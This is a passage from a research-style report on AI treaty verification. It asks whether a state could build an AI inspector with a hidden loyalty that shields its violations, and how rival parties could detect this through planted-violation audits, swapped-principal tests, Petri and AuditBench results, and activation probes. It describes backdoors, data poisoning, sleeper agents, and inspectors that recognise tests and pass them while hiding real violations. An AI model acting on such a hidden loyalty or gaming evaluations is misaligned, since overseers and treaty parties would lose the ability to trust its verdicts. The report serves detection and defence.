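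But catching A's violation doesn't expose the loyalty. When the inspector flags one of A's forbidden records, as it does in about 22% of the audits in the example, it looks impartial. The loyalty would have to be exposed some other way, such as by an engineer who talks, or by a later inspector that screens the old records again and finds that a disproportionate share of the misses were A's. The chance of exposure could be well below 22%, and nobody has measured it.

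The builder can also rehearse. Cankaya notes that attackers can secretly test an attack on copies of the verification equipment and use it only once it works reliably. A doesn't need a copy, since it has the inspector itself and can try every published audit on it before B sees the inspector.

Deterrence also has to affect whoever decides to cheat. If a third state tampered with A's training data, that state would benefit and A would probably be blamed, so A's fear of exposure would not restrain the third state. Deterrence may also fail if the inspector is a model that exercises its own judgement. One reader who commented on Cankaya's draft objected that deterrence assumes an adversary that cares about futures in which it has been caught, and a misaligned model may not. Even if A's officials care a great deal, the inspector decides which violations to pass after deployment, and it might take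 risks that they would have refused. A cautious builder might therefore prefer a crude backdoor because it is predictable.

Cankaya lists whether random checks could deter backdoors as an open question. Judging by the arithmetic, they probably could if exposure would do the builder severe harm and be hard to explain away.

### Blaming the equipment

A failed check may be a malfunction, and A can always claim that it was. Suppose A can pass off four in five detections as technical faults. An honest inspector still notices 99% of A's violations, but A is punished for only about 20% of them. That is below the 25% threshold, so cheating is worth the risk even though the inspector is honest. Harack and colleagues compare cyber attacks with wars between states. States often can't tell who launched a cyber attack, so the threat of punishment is weak and attacks are common. Wars are rare, and there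 is little doubt about who is fighting them.

A rigged verdict is even easier to explain away than an altered file. The file demonstrably fails to match its fingerprint, but an inspector can pass off calling an unclear record "compliant" as a judgement that someone else would have made differently.

Even when B is certain that A cheated, it may not be able to convince anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi describe a case where Bob catches Alice cheating but can't prove it to a judge, because he could have forged the record of their exchange himself. Alice therefore loses her reputation only with Bob. They propose a protocol that gives Bob a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check. Nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, and publishing one doesn't reveal Bob's private data.

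Their protocol also deals with a cheat that stops responding when a question would incriminate it. Alice must commit to answers to every possible challenge before she can know which one Bob has chosen. Cankaya's simpler rule, that missing data counts as a failed check, has a similar purpose.

A loses more if its cheating is proven publicly, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. If A would lose 3G from a private accusation but 9G from a public certificate, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 25% to 10%. The loyal inspector's 22% chance of detecting cheating would then be enough.

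A treaty could get something close to such certificates for altered or missing files, because the fingerprints are fixed in advance. It couldn't get them for misjudgements, because no calculation can prove to a third state that the inspector should have called a piece of code forbidden research. A therefore has the most room for denial with the violations that most need an AI to find them.

### When nobody trusts the verdict

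Suspicion of the inspector makes its verdicts less convincing even if it is honest. Suppose the other members of the treaty think there is a 10% chance that B cheated, and the inspector's final verdict, after any investigation, is that B did. If they believe the inspector accuses 90% of cheats and 1% of innocent parties, they should now be 91% sure that B is guilty. If they also think there is a 20% chance that A rigged it to accuse B whatever the evidence, they should be only 33% sure. Even a 5% chance of rigging lowers the figure to 63%.

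B can benefit from this without proof, just by pointing out that A built the inspector. If the other members act only when they are at least two-thirds sure that B cheated, either level of suspicion protects B even when it did cheat. B can work this out in advance, so an honest inspector that few people trust may fail to deter B.

A can't use the same excuse, because hardly anyone will believe that A rigged its own inspector against itself, though A could claim that someone else did. An inspector built by A is therefore more convincing when it reports that A cheated or that B complied than when it reports that A complied or that B cheated. The treaty needs it to be convincing in all four cases.

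Suspicion also helps people who never wanted the agreement. In 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Opponents of the ban pointed out that a state might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but how easily a state could use it depended on uncertain assumptions, and opponents chose the ones that suited them. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley is writing about detection limits rather than rigged inspectors, but opponents of an AI treaty could similarly argue that no test had ruled out a secret loyalty in the inspector.

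An honest A also suffers. Harack and colleagues say one purpose of verification is to let a state that keeps its promises show that it does. If A obeys the limit for ten years and its own inspector confirms this every time, B learns very little about A, and A gains little credit for its restraint.

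## Could a builder give a model a hidden loyalty today?

Published experiments leave little doubt that a builder who controls a model's training can plant a crude backdoor in it today. Nobody has published a demonstration of the most sophisticated kind of hidden loyalty, in which the model works out for itself what the builder wants and when it is safe to act.

### Outsiders, insiders and owners

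Most research on tampering assumes an attacker who doesn't own the model and has to get changes past the people who do. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems that hide their goals, points out that this gives the developer two advantages. The developer controls every point where an outsider can reach the training, so it can restrict access and require several people to approve a change. If tampering gets through anyway, it leaves traces in logs, stored data and version histories, which the developer can search.

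An outsider who plants text on the open internet can't control whether it survives the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", and it sometimes works. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through text left in public code repositories. The data for the later, more selective stages of training is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider.

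A has none of these difficulties with its own inspector. It picks the training data, decides when training is finished, designs the tests and keeps the logs, so any traces of the loyalty are in A's files. A would also take care not to train the loyalty away, while an outsider's tampering must survive whatever training the developer does afterwards.

Company executives are somewhere in between. Banerjee and Aarne single them out among insiders because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Insiders risk prosecution for planting a loyalty. If A's government ordered it, an engineer would probably be safe from prosecution for following the order but could go to prison for telling B.

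B might still hope that someone involved reveals the loyalty, but that may become less likely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which named secret loyalties as a distinct threat, describes the leaders of AI projects as a greater risk than foreign adversaries, especially once they have replaced their employees with obedient AI systems. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other human knowing.

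AI companies are handing more of their work to AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents with bad goals of their own, but the same figures suggest that fewer people would be able to notice a bad order from company leaders.

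Banerjee and Aarne group the defences against tampering into four kinds. They look quite different when the developer is the suspect.

| Defence | Against an outsider | Against A, the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the developer's systems | Keeps intruders away from the training | Useless, because A already has access |
| Screening the training data | Can remove what an outsider planted | Useless unless B can see the data too |
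| Auditing the finished model | Can expose tampering | Works if B runs the audit, though A can rehearse for it |
| Monitoring the model in use | Can block harmful acts | Works only if A didn't also build the monitor |

In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues ask companies to apply strict access rules to executives as well as staff. But someone inside the company has to enforce those rules, and if A's government wants the hidden loyalty, there may be nobody who would enforce them.

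### What researchers have planted so far

In January 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, reported that backdoors in language models could survive safety training, which developers use to remove harmful behaviour. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, it also found that training a model against attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. B would therefore gain little assurance from a right to retrain A's inspector before it entered service.

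MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that fairly simple checks on a model's internal activity can detect backdoors like Hubinger's, but it is an open question whether the checks would work on a model trained to defeat them. However, Kwon and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Clarke and colleagues, who found that mixing poisoned data with clean data can strengthen some backdoors.

Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be one in four million. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

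The figure of 250 matters mainly for a third state that wants to corrupt A's inspector from outside, since A itself can use as many documents as it likes. It also makes A's denials more believable, since A could blame somebody else for any backdoor B finds. However, the backdoors tested were simple links between a trigger and a response, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current frontier standards.

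In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger planted something close to a loyalty by training three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

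At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations with the right politician but the wrong circumstances, and in at most one in 100 with the right circumstances but a different politician. These rates are slight overestimates, because the AI judge that scored the conversations sometimes marked loyalty where a human reader didn't.

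The loyalty was also rather brittle. The rate fell to between 40% and 50% when the conversations were run by an automated auditing agent that knew both the politician and the circumstances. This test used only 20 conversations per model. Lamerton and Roger think that a well-resourced attacker with better data could close this gap.

An ordinary backdoor in the middle-sized model, with a fixed phrase triggering a fixed sentence, worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%.

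In the earlier example, cheating is worth the risk for A if the treaty inspector shields all of A's violations, but not if it shields only 70% of them. B samples 5,000 of A's records, one in 1,000 shows a violation, and A would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain (G) by succeeding. An inspector that shields 70% of the violating records and recognises 90% of the rest still recognises 27% of the violations. The chance of at least one detection is then 74%, and A loses 1.96G on average. Even if the inspector decided once, with a 70% chance of shielding, whether to shield the whole forbidden run, A would face about a 30% chance of detection, above the 25% threshold beyond which cheating isn't worth the risk.

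A backdoor that failed only once in 100 records would cut the chance of detection to about 4%. Based on the published results, A could cheat profitably with a backdoor but not with the kind of loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's work.

Their backdoor sometimes went off without its trigger, in 21% of cases at worst and in 1% after longer training. People would notice this flaw in a chatbot that added an irrelevant sentence about a politician, but it would be nearly invisible in an AI inspector, because "compliant" is the right finding for most records anyway.

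### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4 was found in July 2025 to consult Elon Musk's views. According to Kwon and colleagues, xAI said this unintended behaviour emerged from the model's knowledge of its own origins.

If xAI's account is right, the case shows undisclosed favouritism in a deployed frontier model but not a planted loyalty. It is also weak evidence about how well such a preference could be hidden, since this one was discovered.

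xAI's explanation is plausible. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways in which such a loyalty could arise by accident. Loyalty to one's makers is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and it is a common trait among the people and fictional characters in the training data. A model might also learn to serve the boss if doing so happened to earn high marks in training.

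An inspector built by A could start to favour A in the same way. A could also cite the Grok case as a precedent if it claimed that a planted loyalty was an accident. The essay argues that a mild preference for a prominent figure would not incriminate anyone, but that a loyalty that seemed designed for stealth would be much harder to explain away. So if B finds that the inspector favours A, it should next check whether the favouritism disappears in situations that look like tests.

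In an intermediate case, A might discover during its own testing that the inspector has an accidental preference for A, say nothing and deploy it anyway. B would be no better off than if somebody had planted the preference.

### What a rigged inspector would need

A hidden loyalty is useful to A only if A can give the model the loyalty A intends, the model keeps that loyalty hidden, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to do something for A. An AI inspector that only reads records and returns findings probably already meets all three conditions.

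An inspector can easily meet the loyalty condition, because returning "compliant" on records of a certain kind is close to what the fixed-phrase backdoor did. The main danger for A is that the model learns something slightly different from what A intended. Lamerton and Roger saw this in a cruder version of their middle-sized model, which also activated for other politicians in up to 19% of conversations, mostly for those with a similar political profile. An inspector with the same fault might shield states that resemble A, including some that A would like to see caught.

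A hidden loyalty is also easier to conceal in an AI inspector than in a chatbot. Nobody holds long conversations with an inspector, and a model that has merely learned to pass certain records has no plan to reveal. If it has to write out its reasoning, it can give the ordinary reasons for passing a record. Whether the loyalty stays hidden then depends mostly on how well the other parties test the model. In Lamerton and Roger's study, black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

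A model that can do an inspector's job can also do it dishonestly. But A needs the inspector's finding to count. If a model that B built also reviews the evidence, the hidden loyalty will mostly produce disagreements between the two models, which A wants to avoid.

Nobody has tested any of this on an AI treaty inspector. The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, which held ordinary conversations and did not read data-centre records. But an inspector's inputs are more uniform than conversations and it has far fewer possible outputs, so giving it a hidden loyalty should, if anything, be easier.

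### Could the loyalty use its own judgement?

Suppose the treaty gives A's system much wider powers, so that it chooses what to inspect, argues contested cases, halts data centres and helps to train its own successor. A secret code name in the records is no longer enough, because A can't foresee every situation in which it would like help. A would want the system to use its own judgement about how to serve A, and researchers disagree about how hard it would be to instil that kind of loyalty.

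Joe Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, argues that giving a model a hidden loyalty is probably harder than planting a backdoor. A backdoored model learns a fixed response to a fixed pattern, while a loyal one has to pursue its goal in situations its training didn't cover. Kwon expects this to take considerably more poisoned data, which would give anyone screening the data more chances to find the poisoning.

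One reader of the post strongly disagreed, arguing that large models have already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a person secretly loyal to it would behave. Their training data is also full of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who push an agenda while trying not to show it. On this view, a builder only has to connect a cue to behaviour the model has already learned. The reader pointed to an experiment in which a model answered as Adolf Hitler only when a particular cue was present, and thought a secretly loyal assistant would be about as easy to produce.

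Kwon conceded that the knowledge is already there but said the hard part is getting the model to act on it as its own goal. A model might learn to help users who say they want to help the Party, but that doesn't mean it would notice an opportunity to do so while writing software for an American drone programme and take it unasked. The reader replied that the best way to find out would be to do the training.

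Lamerton and Roger's comparison gives Kwon some support, since the loyalty needed more than 60 times as many examples as the backdoor and still worked less reliably. But their largest model was small by current standards, and the reader's argument depends on models with a great deal of knowledge. Kwon and colleagues list as an open question in their research agenda whether current methods can produce the broader kinds of loyalty at all.

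The number of poisoned examples needed, whether 250 or 250,000, also matters mainly to an attacker who has to slip them past a developer. A is training its own model and can use as many as it likes, unless B gets to see the training data. Kwon acknowledges in a footnote that an attacker who got control of the developer's own tools for shaping a model's behaviour might avoid the data problem entirely, and a builder has that control from the start. For A, the harder question is whether the loyalty would be reliable.

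A builder would have good reason to doubt that they could give a model a hidden loyalty today. To instil a particular goal, they would have to solve a version of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and be confident that the solution worked. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on many unrelated ones. The builder could end up with an enforcer that is loyal to nobody, and both the builder and the other party would then have been deceived about its loyalty.

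"A's interests" is also a vague goal. Over a ten-year treaty, A may change its government, quarrel with an ally or decide that it would prefer the limit to hold. The enforcer would have to know whether it serves the state, the ruling party or the official who ordered the loyalty. To keep up with such changes, it would probably need a way to receive instructions and verify that they come from A. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats this need as a weakness, because a defender could impersonate the principal and watch how the model responds. An enforcer sealed inside a secure facility may get no instructions, and would then have to keep serving A's interests as they stood when training ended.

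A general enforcer is also harder to conceal. Kwon argues that such a model may have to consider on every input whether to act for its principal, and that this deliberation could leave traces even when the model decides not to act. But Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. The misaligned models had bad goals rather than a hidden principal, and a rival state would presumably search more thoroughly than a standard test does. Still, A has less reason than it did a few years ago to worry that others would detect its enforcer's loyalty.

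The capability condition is changing fastest. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger of secret loyalties depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available, but it was considering systems that could help someone seize a country. An enforcer needs much less ability if the treaty gives it enough authority. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues note that people still set the overall direction and make the most consequential decisions.

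If AI systems come to train their successors with little supervision, an enforcer with a hidden loyalty could pass it on. Kwon sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because a model can favour its principal in countless ways but can influence its successors only through the training process, which people can monitor closely. They will probably use other AI systems for much of that monitoring. Researchers have already backdoored a safety classifier, a model that screens what other models read and write, so B would want to be sure that A hadn't built the monitoring systems too.

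## Can the other parties find a hidden loyalty by testing the enforcer?

B can question A's inspector and give it records to judge without seeing its weights or training data, so this is probably the audit that A would accept most readily. Such tests can catch a loyalty that affects many verdicts, but they are poor at catching one that only a rare signal triggers. They are also less effective if the inspector can detect that it is being tested.

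### Asking the model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in a model, then tried to expose it with five techniques that need only the model's inputs and outputs. They asked the model outright whom it served. They wrote the first words of its answer and let it finish, and did the same with a private scratchpad in which it planned its reply. They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a phrase such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". They also wrote a single user message and let the model write both sides of the conversation from there.

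Each model answered ten prompts per technique three times each, for a total of 150 answers at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The table shows the share of answers in which the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it. The diluted models are three additional models trained on data that contained only 3% to 12.5% loyalty examples.

| What the auditor knew | Untrained models | Three main models | Three diluted models |
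|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also when the loyalty activates, but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the principal, but not when it activates | 0% | 3–6% | 0–1% |
| Both | 0% | 5–17% | 1–4% |

Auditors who knew that the loyalty activated for users with extreme views, but not which politician it served, found nothing. Auditors who knew only the politician did slightly better. Their best result with any one technique was five answers in 30 (17%), from asking the middle-sized model directly. On the diluted models, no technique did better than one answer in 30.

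These samples are small. Finding nothing in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 11%, and finding nothing in 150 with a rate of up to about 2%. The models were also small, and all of them served the same politician.

Confessions are weak evidence as well. Language models under this kind of pressure often produce false confessions of hidden objectives, so Lamerton and Roger counted a confession only if it named the right politician, circumstances and behaviour. An AI judge flagged 106 answers, but a person who checked them confirmed only 71. B doesn't know the details of any hidden loyalty, so it can't check a confession this way. If the inspector confesses to serving A, A can correctly reply that models with no hidden loyalty sometimes produce such confessions.

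### Petri, an automated auditor

The same study used Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, an AI auditor receives a short written brief, plays the user, invents a scenario and talks to the model over many turns to try to draw out bad behaviour. Other models then score the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). B could therefore run Petri without relying on an AI company in A, as long as B also picked the model that plays the auditor.

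Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations per model at each level of knowledge. Unless the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the loyal models scored about the same as untrained ones. When it knew both, human readers of the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with an untrained copy of the smallest model, which would encourage an extreme user no matter who benefited. The diluted models showed the loyalty in three of 300 conversations.

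### What B knows that these auditors didn't

B doesn't have to guess who the principal is, because A and A's allies are the obvious suspects. B therefore has at least the information assumed in the fourth row of the table, where 150 answers produced five to nine detections for each main model and at most one for each diluted model.

B can also guess that a loyal inspector would be useful to A when a record shows A breaking the limit. If the loyalty covers every such record, B knows as much as the auditors who knew everything. If it activates only when a code name appears, B knows little beyond who the principal is.

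Auditors who know both can use a swapped-principal test. Lamerton and Roger repeated their audit of the middle-sized model with the names of four other politicians in place of the one it served. The model revealed the loyalty in nine of 50 answers (18%) about its real principal, and in two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) about each of the others. The margins of error overlap, so one comparison of this size proves little. But the real principal scored higher than all four others, and also stood out on three of Petri's four scoring scales. The swap controls for the problem with the untrained model, because behaviour that a model shows towards everybody cancels out.

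When the auditors knew the politician but not the circumstances, Petri showed no meaningful difference between the names, because the loyalty hardly ever activated. They would have had to try many possible circumstances for each suspect. Testing five suspects in 100 guessed circumstances each, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 10,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search over even a moderately broad range computationally prohibitive. A state could probably afford 10,000 conversations, but it couldn't be sure that the right circumstance was among the 100 it guessed.

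### Other hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on a wider range of secrets in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

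With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it transcripts from Petri reduced this to 30.9%, because it spent its effort following up Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied pieces of raw text for the target to continue. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the groups differently, and A would presumably train its inspector like the hardest group.

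One of the behaviours resembles an inspector's favouritism. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this. When the investigator instead had the model write the user's side of conversations, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model version.

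B could have A's inspector write sample records in the same way. If a strange project name kept turning up in the ones from A, B could test that name. But such tools barely helped on the hardest group of models, so this might not work on an inspector that A had trained the same way.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one. This favours B, which already suspects that the inspector serves A. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better. But they warn that their models may be easier to audit than models trained less narrowly to behave badly.

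### Planting violations

Party B can test an AI inspector for a hidden loyalty without getting it to admit one. The inspector's job is to return findings, so B can check whether those findings depend on whose record it is inspecting.

B can do this with matched controls. It submits each violation twice, once under the name of a laboratory in A and once under the name of one in B, and mixes many such pairs with innocent records in random order. It then compares how often the inspector reports violations under each name. This is a swapped-principal test in which the violation itself provides the circumstances.

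Suppose the inspector recognises a share p₁ of the violations under B's name and p₂ under A's. B wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing one that exists (the power). The number of cases it needs under each name is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 200 for recognition rates of 90% and 80%. The same approach works for the other kinds of bias in this report's earlier examples.

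| What B measures | Under B's name | Under A's name | Cases needed per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations recognised | 90% | 80% | 200 |
| Violations recognised | 90% | 6% | Fewer than 10 |
| Failed checks treated as suspicious | 15% | 5% | 140 |
| Innocent records flagged | 1.2% | 1% | 43,000 |

The second row matters most to A. In the earlier example, cheating is worth the risk only if the inspector misses about 94% of A's violations. A few planted cases would expose an inspector that always missed that many. Biases that are hard to detect, such as recognising 80% of violations instead of 90%, hardly help A to cheat.

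A small bias in false accusations is harder to find, but B can test for it by changing the names on its own innocent records, and it has plenty of those. Running 43,000 records through an AI model twice takes a modest amount of compute.

Pairing the records also reduces the number of cases B needs. If the inspector makes the same honest mistakes under both names, only the pairs with different verdicts are informative. About 80 pairs can then be enough to distinguish 90% from 80%. In practice B would need more, because honest models are inconsistent, as Rowstron's auditor was. This random variation affects both parties equally, so it doesn't create a false difference.

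An inspector secretly loyal to A might be careful enough to cheat only on unclear records, where an honest inspector could also make mistakes, so B should plant many of them. If an honest inspector catches only half of these cases, distinguishing a 50% catch rate from a 40% one takes nearly 400 cases per party. B should also submit cases under the names of A's allies, since an inspector that treats A fairly might still shield the ally that trains the forbidden model.

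Nobody has published a test like this on an AI treaty inspector, so these numbers come from the statistics rather than from an experiment.

### Signals too rare to find by chance

Matched controls can't find a loyalty that never activates during the test. If an inspector misbehaves on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of including such an input. A 95% chance would take about three million tests.

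A deliberately chosen trigger can be much rarer than that. If it is a project name made of two words from a list of 10,000, there are 100 million possible names. B could plant a thousand violations, and the inspector could report every one, whichever party's name was on them. That would be good evidence that the inspector reports violations like those, but A's real forbidden run would carry the trigger name, which B never tried, so the inspector could still fail to report it.

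B could extend the swapped-principal test to A's real records, though this suggestion would need trying out. Software inside the sealed facility could give the inspector each record twice, once as A submitted it and once with random substitutes for the project names, file names and comments. None of these should affect whether a run broke the cap, so a verdict that changed with them would point to a trigger. But a trigger could also be a pattern in the figures, which the software couldn't alter without altering the evidence.

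In the abstract of their study, Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors probably also need to screen the training data and examine the model's weights.

### An inspector that recognises tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An AI inspector with this ability could report every planted violation and hide the real ones, without needing a code name.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked. They also assume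 that the models answer honestly, which an enforcer with a hidden loyalty might not do.

Models are also mentioning less often that they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who relied on the models' written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

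Donnelly and colleagues then built a model that marks its answers with a section sign (§) when it thinks a prompt is a test, but mostly doesn't mention this in its written reasoning. On a standard set of exam questions, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers but remarked that the question looked like a test in only 17%. Methods that read its internal activity didn't reliably detect when it recognized a test without saying so. However, this model relied on obvious cues. On two sets of tests where it carried out tasks as an agent, it added the sign in 0% and 0.2% of cases.

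Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open models. A builder who wanted its enforcer to behave well only in tests would try to make recognising a test have a large effect.

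How accurately would the inspector have to tell tests from real violations to hide its loyalty to A? Suppose it reports 90% of violations under B's name. Under A's name, it reports 90% of the violations it thinks are tests and none of those it thinks are real.

| Share of planted cases the inspector recognises as tests | Planted violations reported under A's name | Cases B needs per party |
|---|---|---|
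| 0% | 0% | 5 |
| 50% | 45% | 15 |
| 90% | 81% | 240 |
| 99% | 89% | 18,000 |

An inspector with a hidden loyalty has to recognise nearly all of the tests to avoid being caught. Recognising half of them hardly weakens the audit, because the inspector gives itself away on the other half.

The enforcer also has to avoid mistaking a real violation by A for a test, because it would then report the violation. In the earlier example, cheating is worth the risk only if the enforcer makes this mistake with at most about 6% of A's real violations. The best model in the study by Li and colleagues scored 89%. If its ratings of tests and of real records follow bell curves of the same width, a model that good would recognise about 58% of the tests while staying within the 6% limit. B would need about 20 planted cases per party to catch it.

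The result is better for A if the inspector decides only once whether the whole forbidden run is real. The inspector can then be wrong about a quarter of the time, which lets it recognise about 86% of the tests. B would need about 125 planted runs per party, which is still manageable.

These figures are more encouraging for B than the usual worry about evaluation awareness suggests, but they come from transcripts of chats and coding sessions. A could train its inspector to tell B's planted records from real ones, and nobody has measured how well that would work. The models are also improving quickly.

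### Making planted cases look real

The calculation above shows how much B gains from making its tests hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as giving a model unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as implausible users or obviously planted temptations. Better-written scenarios and a classifier that made the auditor rewrite unrealistic messages together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

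Once the scenarios hid the temptations better, some models overlooked them, so the test no longer measured what those models would do when tempted. An honest inspector could likewise miss a violation that B had disguised too well. Because B disguises both copies equally, such misses leave B with fewer usable cases but don't bias the comparison.

Using material from real deployments also makes audits more realistic. In research from its fellows programme, Anthropic gave the automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its "realism win rate", a measure of how well the audits pass for real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. UK AISI built an addition to Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

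B has better test material than most auditors because its own data centres constantly produce real records. It should alter these rather than have an AI write new ones. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affected how much it seemed like a test, mostly through its style. Every model they used as a judge rated one Claude model's transcripts the most like real use. If B had an AI write its planted records, an inspector might similarly notice that they all read as if the same model had written them.

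Some cues that a model is being tested can't be removed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so such a task is good evidence of a test. This applies to A's inspector before it enters service, when every record it sees is a test. Once it is in service, checking for violations by A is part of its normal job, and B can hide planted cases among the real ones.

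Planted violations can then far outnumber real ones. Suppose B plants 200 violations a year under A's name and A commits five real ones. About 98% of the records that show a violation by A are planted. Even if the inspector notices a clue that is ten times as common in real violations as in planted ones, the record still has an 80% chance of being planted. An inspector that weighs the risk of exposure should therefore report nearly all the violations it finds, including the real ones. These odds don't affect an inspector that waits for a code name, because it doesn't weigh the risk.

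Planting test cases while the inspector is in service needs A's help, though. If B forged a record in A's name, it wouldn't match the fingerprints from A's data centres and would fail that check before the inspector read it. A would have to run the planted job on its own chips at the request of B or a neutral body, and would then know which of its violations were planted. A couldn't openly tell the inspector, but it could signal which violations were real by putting a code name in their records.

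## Can they find it by examining the weights?

Planted violations can't expose a trigger that B never tries. But something in the inspector's weights must respond to that trigger, and a party that holds the weights can look for it. That party can also watch the model's internal activity as it reads a record, and check whether A's identity affects the verdicts in a way that no comparable state's does. Such methods have found crude backdoors in fairly small models, sometimes very accurately. They work much less well when the builder knows what the auditor will look for, as A may well.

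### Reading the model's activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model, such as whether it is about to misbehave.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper agents, models with a backdoor that made them behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, explains the recipe. The researchers wrote pairs of contrasting prompts, which the formula labels true and false, and recorded the activations h(x) at the end of each prompt x. They then subtracted one average from the other:

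u = average of h(x) over the true prompts − average of h(x) over the false prompts

The probe scores a new input by how far its activations point in the direction u. The prompts used to fit the probe didn't need to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probes still scored above 99% in tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This means that, given one input that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe would rank them correctly more than 99 times in 100.

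A probe like this responds when the trigger is present, so it is more useful once the inspector is in use than in an audit beforehand. A's real records would contain the code name that B never thought to test. Suppose five of the 5,000 records B samples contain it, and the probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the others. It would flag about 54 records, four or five of which contain the code name. B could then have its own model reread all 54.

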